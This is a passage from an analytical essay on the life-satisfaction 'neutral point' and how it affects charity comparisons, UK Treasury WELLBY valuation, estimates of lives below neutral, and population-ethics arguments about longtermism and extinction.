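IDinsight's survey also raises a problem for AMF, because its respondents rated their lives at 2.21 on average, far below the 4.95 that Plant and colleagues assumed for people saved from malaria. Only the gap between the score and the neutral point enters the formula, so an error of one point in either changes the result by the same amount. With a score of 2.21 and a neutral point of 0.56, AMF produces about 34 WELLBYs per $1,000, less than the institute's 2024 figure for StrongMinds but twice GiveWell's. The comparison is rough, because IDinsight surveyed very poor people at one moment, while 4.95 is a forecast for the next fifty years. Still, critics who use the survey's low neutral point should at least consider using its low scores too.

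### The price of a WELLBY in UK policy

In the UK, the neutral point affects even policies that only improve lives, because the government used it to set the monetary value of a WELLBY. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal* recommends £13,000 per WELLBY in 2019 prices, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000. Its *Wellbeing discussion paper* (2021), a technical review that is not government policy, explains how these values were derived.

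The low figure is based on the value of a quality-adjusted life year (QALY), or one year in full health, which the government put at £70,158 in 2019 prices. The calculation sets full health at 8, because people without health problems report a life satisfaction of about 8, and sets death at 1. The difference is seven points, so a QALY equals seven WELLBYs, and one WELLBY is worth £70,158 ÷ 7 = £10,023. The high figure of £16,000 comes from a separate study of how much income people would give up for higher life satisfaction, and £13,000 is the midpoint.

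The paper cites Peasgood and colleagues' neutral point of 2 but describes it as probably too high, since about 0.01% of people take their own lives while a much larger share report a score of 2 or lower. This is weak evidence, because people with low scores may go on living for reasons that the definition of the neutral point sets aside. The paper also mentions, as evidence in the other direction, that people who describe their health as "very bad" still average about 5. It assumes a neutral point of 1 and calls for more research.

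Other choices would have given these prices, if the high figure stays at £16,000:

| Score equivalent to death | Price based on the QALY | Midpoint with £16,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | £8,770 | £12,400 |
| 1 (used) | £10,023 | £13,000 |
| 2 | £11,693 | £13,800 |
| 5 | £23,386 | £19,700 |

Moving the neutral point between 0 and 2 hardly changes the recommended price of a one-point improvement in life satisfaction for a year, but setting it at 5 would raise that price by half. In an example from the Treasury's guidance, a programme that improves life satisfaction by 0.2 points for two years is worth £2,600 per person per year. With a neutral point of 5, it would be worth about £3,900. This method keeps the price of a healthy year fixed, so a higher neutral point makes improvements more valuable without changing the value of life-saving policies measured in QALYs.

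The value placed on a QALY matters more than the choice of neutral point between 0 and 2. According to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *How should government choose between different life saving policy options* (2025), the health department uses £70,000 per QALY to appraise policies, but NICE, which assesses treatments for the National Health Service, generally uses £20,000 to £30,000. Dividing NICE's figures by seven gives a WELLBY worth only about £2,900 to £4,300.

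Taking the midpoint also removes the equivalence with the QALY that the method was meant to preserve. Seven WELLBYs are supposed to equal one QALY, worth £70,158, but at £13,000 each they are worth £91,000. A department that valued extra years of life in WELLBYs would therefore value life-saving policies about 30% more highly than one that used QALYs.

### Comparing lost years with years in poverty

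Researchers can compare longer lives with better ones without using a life satisfaction scale. Decerf, Sterck and Hoy (2025), in *For Shorter or Poorer*, estimated how many years in poverty are as bad as losing one year of life. They surveyed about 20,000 people online in Colombia, India, Indonesia, Nigeria, South Africa, the UK and the US.

Respondents imagined having a painless disease that would kill them in 4, 10 or 20 years. A drug could extend their lives, but paying for it would leave their household poor for the rest of their lives. The researchers varied the number of extra years. If someone is indifferent between 10 years at their present standard of living and 20 years in poverty, they value a year in poverty half as much as a year out of it. For them, spending two years in poverty is therefore as great a loss as dying one year earlier. If someone with 10 years left turns down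 even 40 extra years, they consider 50 years in poverty worse than 10 years out of it, so they value a year in poverty less than a fifth as much.

Many respondents were reluctant to take the drug. In the first wave of the survey, the median answers implied that living in poverty removes about 87% of the value of a year, and in the second wave, 95%. The averages were 67% and 76%. Decerf and colleagues conclude that one lost year is equivalent to between one and two years in poverty and suggest 1.33 as a benchmark. Nigerians were the most willing to accept poverty in return for a longer life. Showing some respondents photographs of how poor households in their country live made little difference.

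Decerf and colleagues assume that a year in poverty is no worse than a year lost to death. They accept that some destitute people might be worse off than dead, but argue that policies "can hardly be designed" on the view that a poor person's death is an improvement. They count poverty as exactly as bad as death for respondents who said life would not be worth living in poverty and who never accepted the drug. Disability-adjusted life years, a common measure in global health, likewise allow no state worse than death.

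This assumption keeps the neutral point at or below the level of wellbeing in poverty, but the answers still suggest that it could be quite high. Suppose, for example, that people score 4 in poverty and 6 outside it. If poverty removes half the value of a year, the two-point drop is half the distance from 6 to the neutral point, so the neutral point is 2. If poverty removes three quarters of the value, the neutral point is about 3.3. Both figures are well above the answers most people gave in the 2023 pilot by Samuelsson and colleagues.

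The poverty survey may not support that reading. The drug would impoverish the respondent's whole household, so a parent might refuse it to protect their children, even if a longer life in poverty would be good for the parent. Most respondents were also imagining becoming poor, which may seem worse to them than being poor seems to people who have lived in poverty for years. In Nigeria, the poorest of the seven countries, the median answer implied that poverty removes 64% of the value of a year, compared with about 90% in the UK and the US.

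## How many people live below the neutral point, and what follows for population ethics and the long-term future

The neutral point determines how many people count as having lives that are bad for them. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill tentatively puts the figure at about 10% of the world's population, or some 800 million. His book defends longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is a key moral priority. Longtermists usually want humanity to survive partly because they expect future people to have good lives, so the number of people who have bad lives now matters to their case.

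### MacAskill's estimate of 10%

MacAskill compared answers to the Cantril ladder with estimates of the neutral point from two surveys. IDinsight's survey put it at about 0.6 in Ghana and Kenya, and he reports that the survey by Peasgood and colleagues put it between 1 and 2 in the UK. The *End Notes* to What We Owe The Future take the distribution of ladder answers from the 2017 World Happiness Report, in which about 5% of people answered 0 or 1 and another 5% answered 2.

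These figures fit 5% of people living below the neutral point better than they fit 10%. If the neutral point is 0.6, only people who answer 0 are below it, and if it is 1.5, people who answer 1 are below it too. People who answer 2 would be below it only if it were higher than 2, and neither survey found a neutral point that high.

MacAskill himself calls it "a big if" whether the survey evidence can be taken at face value. He notes that IDinsight's sample was small and that interviews suggested some respondents had misunderstood the question. About half the answers implied that no step on the ladder is below neutral, and a significant minority implied that life at 0 is infinitely bad.

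Grilo (2022), in *Global life satisfaction distribution*, arrived at 6.4% with a neutral point of 0.949. Instead of counting answers, Grilo modelled each of 142 countries as a bell curve cut off at 0 and 10. Interpolating between the published results, and rounding the modelled scores to whole numbers, allows a comparison with the observed answers:

| Neutral point | Answers below it | Observed share | Modelled share |
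|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | under 5% | about 3% |
| 2 | 0 and 1 | about 5% | about 10% |
| 2.5 | 0, 1 and 2 | about 10% | about 19% |

The model puts roughly twice as many people at 2 or below as the survey found. This is more likely because the model's curves are too wide than because the years differ. Grilo's stated formula for the spread of scores divides the width of a 95% confidence interval by 1.9 instead of the standard 3.92, which alone would double the spread in every country.

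With a neutral point of 5, about 41% of the modelled population, or more than three billion people, falls below neutral. The width of the curves affects this estimate less because 5 is close to the world average. However, a smooth curve doesn't capture any tendency for people to answer 5 because it is a convenient middle number, so the true share below neutral may be lower.

### Evidence that avoids the scale

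MacAskill commissioned a survey for his book (cited there as Caviola et al. 2021) that asked people directly whether their lives contained more happiness or more suffering. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, 40% of the American respondents said more happiness, 16% said more suffering, and 44% said the two were about even. Nine percent wished they had never been born. Respondents in India gave similar answers, although Indians score much lower than Americans on the ladder.

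At least 7% of the Americans therefore reported more suffering than happiness without wishing they had never been born. They resemble the woman at 3, who was dissatisfied but wanted to go on living. The large group in the middle is awkward for hedonists because its answers, taken literally, mean that 44% of Americans are exactly at neutral and only 40% are above it. Some of these people may have chosen the middle option because they had never tried to add up their lives.

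Results were better in another survey, by Ed Diener and colleagues, where 74% of people had more positive than negative feelings on the previous day and 18% had more negative ones. MacAskill gives this little weight because of how the researchers calculated the balance. They averaged yes-or-no answers about smiling and enjoyment, then subtracted the average for worry, sadness, depression and anger, so a single laugh could count for as much as a day of depression.

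Matt Killingsworth and colleagues (2020) tried to measure whether people value their experiences at all. They contacted people at random moments and asked whether they would skip what they were doing if they could, for example by being unconscious for a day's work and waking up at home. According to Astral Codex Ten, the combined answers implied that about 12% of people would prefer to skip their lives as a whole, though the blog's author admits to not fully understanding the method.

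People might want to skip even an enjoyable experience out of impatience. In MacAskill's example, a passenger might skip a pleasant car journey to reach a theme park sooner, even though this would only remove some enjoyable time from their life. He gives two replies in the notes to What We Owe The Future. First, in a smaller study, people looked back over their day, with nothing left to be impatient for, and skipped a similar amount. Second, if people skipped whatever was worse than their next activity, happy and unhappy people should skip equally often, but happier people skip much less.

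The second reply shows that impatience is not the whole explanation, but it could still inflate everyone's answers. The studies also measure only the moment-to-moment value of experience. A new parent might gladly skip most of a sleepless month and still judge it one of the best of their life. That judgment matters on a life satisfaction theory, though a hedonist could ignore it.

These results are roughly consistent with 10%, but the questions measure different things, and the agreement may be partly luck.

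### Creating lives

The neutral point concerns people who already exist. Judging whether it is good to create a life at a given score requires a further principle, because death deprives a person of a future, while never being conceived deprives nobody of anything. On the total view, an outcome is better if it contains more total wellbeing. The value of a population in a given year is then the number of people multiplied by the amount by which their average score exceeds the neutral point.

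Grilo's model gives a world average of 5.14. For eight billion people, this implies:

| Neutral point | Average surplus | Total per year, in WELLBYs | Average surplus over a critical level one point higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.14 | 33 billion | 3.14 |
| 2.5 | 2.64 | 21 billion | 1.64 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 1 billion | −0.86 |

As an illustration, suppose that people's scores are comparable and that each point on the scale represents the same change in wellbeing. Moving the neutral point from 1 to 5 then removes about 97% of the value of the world's population. With the neutral point at 5, it is uncertain whether the total is positive, because a slightly lower average would make it negative.

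The neutral point can also decide whether a larger population is better. Suppose the choice is between eight billion people at 6 and ten billion at 5. If the neutral point is N, the totals are 8 × (6 − N) and 10 × (5 − N), which are equal when N is 1. On the total view, the larger population is better only if N is below 1.

On critical-level views, adding a life improves the world only if that life is some distance above neutral. If the neutral point is 2 and the critical level is 4, it is good for someone at 3 to go on living, but creating another person at 3 makes the world worse. Raising the critical level therefore affects decisions about creating people in the same way as raising the neutral point, but doesn't affect decisions about saving them. In a milder version, adding a life between neutral and the critical level makes the world neither better nor worse.

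The standard objection to a positive critical level is the sadistic conclusion. If the critical level is one point above neutral, adding 100 people who are half a point above neutral counts as a loss of 50. Adding ten people who are three points below neutral counts as a loss of only 40. The view therefore implies that creating ten people with bad lives is better than creating a hundred with mildly good ones.

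Some economists and philosophers compare populations by their average wellbeing instead. The neutral point then doesn't affect the ranking, because moving it changes every average by the same amount. But on the average view, adding people in slightly less agony improves a world where everyone is in agony.

Many philosophers reject the assumption that creating happy people is good in itself. Plant (2023), reviewing MacAskill's book in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, objects that MacAskill presents his premises as uncontroversial when they depend on this assumption. MacAskill adopts a low but positive critical level as a compromise between theories he is uncertain about. Plant points out that this is practically identical to the total view, and that a higher level would weaken the case for longtermism. The level depends on which theories the compromise includes and how much weight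 each receives.

### The repugnant conclusion

The best-known objection to the total view is that it implies Derek Parfit's repugnant conclusion, that a vast population whose lives are barely worth living can be better than a smaller one whose members all flourish. Suppose ten billion people are at 9 and the neutral point is 1. Their total surplus is 80 billion, so on the total view a population of more than 800 billion people at 1.1 would be better.

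How repugnant this is depends on what a barely good life is like. With a neutral point of 1, the 800 billion would be worse off than about 95% of people today. With a neutral point of 5, a barely good life would rate 5.1, close to the present world average. A world of such people sounds much less grim, but anyone who adopts a neutral point of 5 for this reason must also accept that several billion people have bad lives now.

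Astral Codex Ten tries to picture lives at the neutral point by assuming that about 10% of people are below it. An American at the tenth percentile of income makes about $15,000 a year. Ranking people by happiness instead gives a much bleaker picture. Since about 8% of Americans are depressed, somebody at the tenth percentile of happiness might be close to a diagnosis of depression.

A reader of the blog argued that the conclusion stops being repugnant once people imagine such a life properly, because one should want to live any life above neutral in addition to one's own. The blog's author replied that the objection is mainly to making people sadder and poorer than they could have been in order to fit in more of them, rather than to how bad the lives are. Anyone who shares this reaction will find the total view unacceptable wherever the neutral point is set.

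The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that any theory of population ethics that avoids the repugnant conclusion must accept some other counterintuitive result, such as the sadistic conclusion or a preference for an unequal population with lower average wellbeing. In 2021, MacAskill and 28 other philosophers signed a statement saying that the repugnant conclusion is not a decisive reason to reject a theory that implies it. Plant replies that many philosophers still think it is.

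### Public intuitions about populations

*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments with 5,776 people, almost all Americans. In one, participants read that happiness and suffering were exactly equally intense and that the people concerned would weigh them equally. On average, they still thought that about 62% of a population had to be happy for its existence to be a good thing, and that a single life had to be happy about 60% of the time. The most common answer in both cases was 51%, so many participants did weigh happiness and suffering equally.

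By the average standard, the 44% of Americans who reported an even balance of happiness and suffering would have lives slightly below neutral. In the surveys about life satisfaction, however, people put the neutral point very low. Perhaps people expect a life at 1 or 2 on the satisfaction scale to contain more happiness than suffering, or perhaps they apply a stricter standard to imaginary worlds than to their own lives.

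Participants thought a world got better when a happy person joined it and worse when an unhappy person did, to about the same degree. They cared about both total and average happiness. When every life was equally happy, they preferred 10,000 people to 1,000, but they preferred one billion to ten billion, even after reading that overcrowding and scarce resources would not be a problem. When total happiness was equal, they preferred 4,000 people at a happiness of 60 to 6,000 people at 40, on a scale from −100 to 100.

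In the experiment closest to the repugnant conclusion, participants compared 1,000 people at a happiness level of 100 with larger, less happy populations. They favoured 100,000 people at 90, but not a billion people at 50. Participants told to reflect were more favourable to the larger populations than those told to follow their gut reaction, though they still leaned slightly against the billion. The repugnant conclusion involves lives that are barely good, which are far worse than a life at 50, so most people would presumably reject it too.

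About a quarter of the people recruited for this experiment misunderstood the zero on the scale, although the instructions described it as a state that feels neither good nor bad. Of the 159 who got it wrong, 96 thought that someone at 0 would be extremely unhappy. Caviola and colleagues excluded them, but surveys about the neutral point could run into the same problem, because 0 is the worst score on an ordinary 0–10 scale and people may carry that meaning over to any scale with a zero.

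### From good lives to preventing extinction

If adding lives above the neutral point makes the world better, and future people will on average be above it, then human survival is good for a reason beyond the interests of people alive now. Because there could be an enormous number of future people, even a small reduction in the risk of extinction could be worth more than very large benefits to the present population. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, distinguishes this argument from the argument that we should prevent extinction because humanity is valuable and worth conserving in its own right. The neutral point has no obvious bearing on that second argument.

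The first argument requires a forecast of how good future lives will be. If scores stay where they are, the average surplus is about 30 times as large with a neutral point of 1 as with one of 5. If the average rises to 8, the surplus is 7 with a neutral point of 1 and 3 with one of 5, so survival is clearly good either way and the neutral point changes its value by a factor of little more than two. If the average falls to 2, survival is still good with a neutral point of 1, but bad with one of 2.5 or 5. We can use today's scores to judge whether lives like present ones are worth creating, but not to predict which of these futures is likely.

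MacAskill's later work compares preventing extinction with making the future better. *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival* treats the value of the future as the chance that humanity survives multiplied by the value of the future if it does. *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* gives an example in which humanity has an 80% chance of surviving but, if it survives, will achieve only 10% of the value it could. Removing all risk of extinction would gain 2% of the value of the best possible future (20% × 10%), while achieving the full value with the risk unchanged would gain 72% (80% × 90%).

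A high neutral point favours improving the future over making sure that there is one, just as it favours therapy over bednets. Suppose a future population of fixed size has an average life satisfaction of 5.14, and the best outcome would be for everyone to reach 10. The population achieves 46% of its possible value (4.14 ÷ 9) if the neutral point is 1, but only about 3% (0.14 ÷ 5) if it is 5.

MacAskill is optimistic mainly because people often pursue good things for their own sake, such as pleasure, friendship or the welfare of others, but seldom pursue bad things that way. Suffering is usually a side effect of something else they want. He therefore expects people to produce more of what is good as they gain wealth and power, and thinks a future close to the best possible is much more likely than one close to the worst. He accepts that the worst future would be worse than the best would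 be good, but thinks the difference in likelihood matters more. He also discusses malevolent dictators, who are an exception and could do great harm.

This argument is more persuasive about the extremes than about what lies between them. Side effects can be enormous even when nobody wants them. American slaughterhouses scalded 440,000 chickens alive in 2019, according to official records cited in the notes to What We Owe The Future, and presumably nobody intended this. A richer civilisation could reduce or multiply such harms, depending on whether it cared about them.

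### The pessimists

Parfit believed that our descendants might make the future very good. Mogensen observes that "'might' falls far short of 'will'", and that pessimists can agree about humanity's potential while expecting people to waste it. Other pessimists, such as David Benatar, don't rely on forecasts. Benatar argues that human lives are not worth starting because of the suffering they contain, and that it would be better if there were no more people. He thinks starting a life is a mistake even when the person is glad to have it, so his view is compatible with MacAskill's survey, in which only 9% of Americans wished they had never been born. The survey is still good evidence about how people regard their lives.

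Others reach a similar conclusion from the asymmetry, the view that creating a miserable person is bad but creating a happy one is neither good nor bad. If 10% of future people will have lives below the neutral point, those lives count against human survival, and the other 90% do not count in its favour. On this view, moving the neutral point changes how bad survival is but cannot make it better than extinction. Some philosophers, including Mogensen, take the asymmetry seriously but argue that it does not support ending human reproduction.

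Plant doubts the case for longtermism on more practical grounds. Even if future lives would be good, he finds no convincing historical example of anyone deliberately changing the course of history for close to a million years. He adds that preventing wars and pandemics is already worthwhile for the sake of people alive today. If so, the neutral point for future lives may matter less for choosing these policies than for justifying them.

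Animals complicate the question further. *Pessimism about the Future*, a philosophical paper on whether extinction would be bad, imagines an asteroid that destroys all sentient life and prevents it from evolving again. But Mogensen notes that some threats to humanity, such as an engineered pandemic, would leave most other species alive. In such cases, the value of human survival depends partly on how people would treat animals and how those animals would fare without people. Todd May argues that humans cause so much animal suffering that human extinction might be desirable. Life satisfaction surveys cannot help to settle this because animals have no scores to compare with a neutral point.
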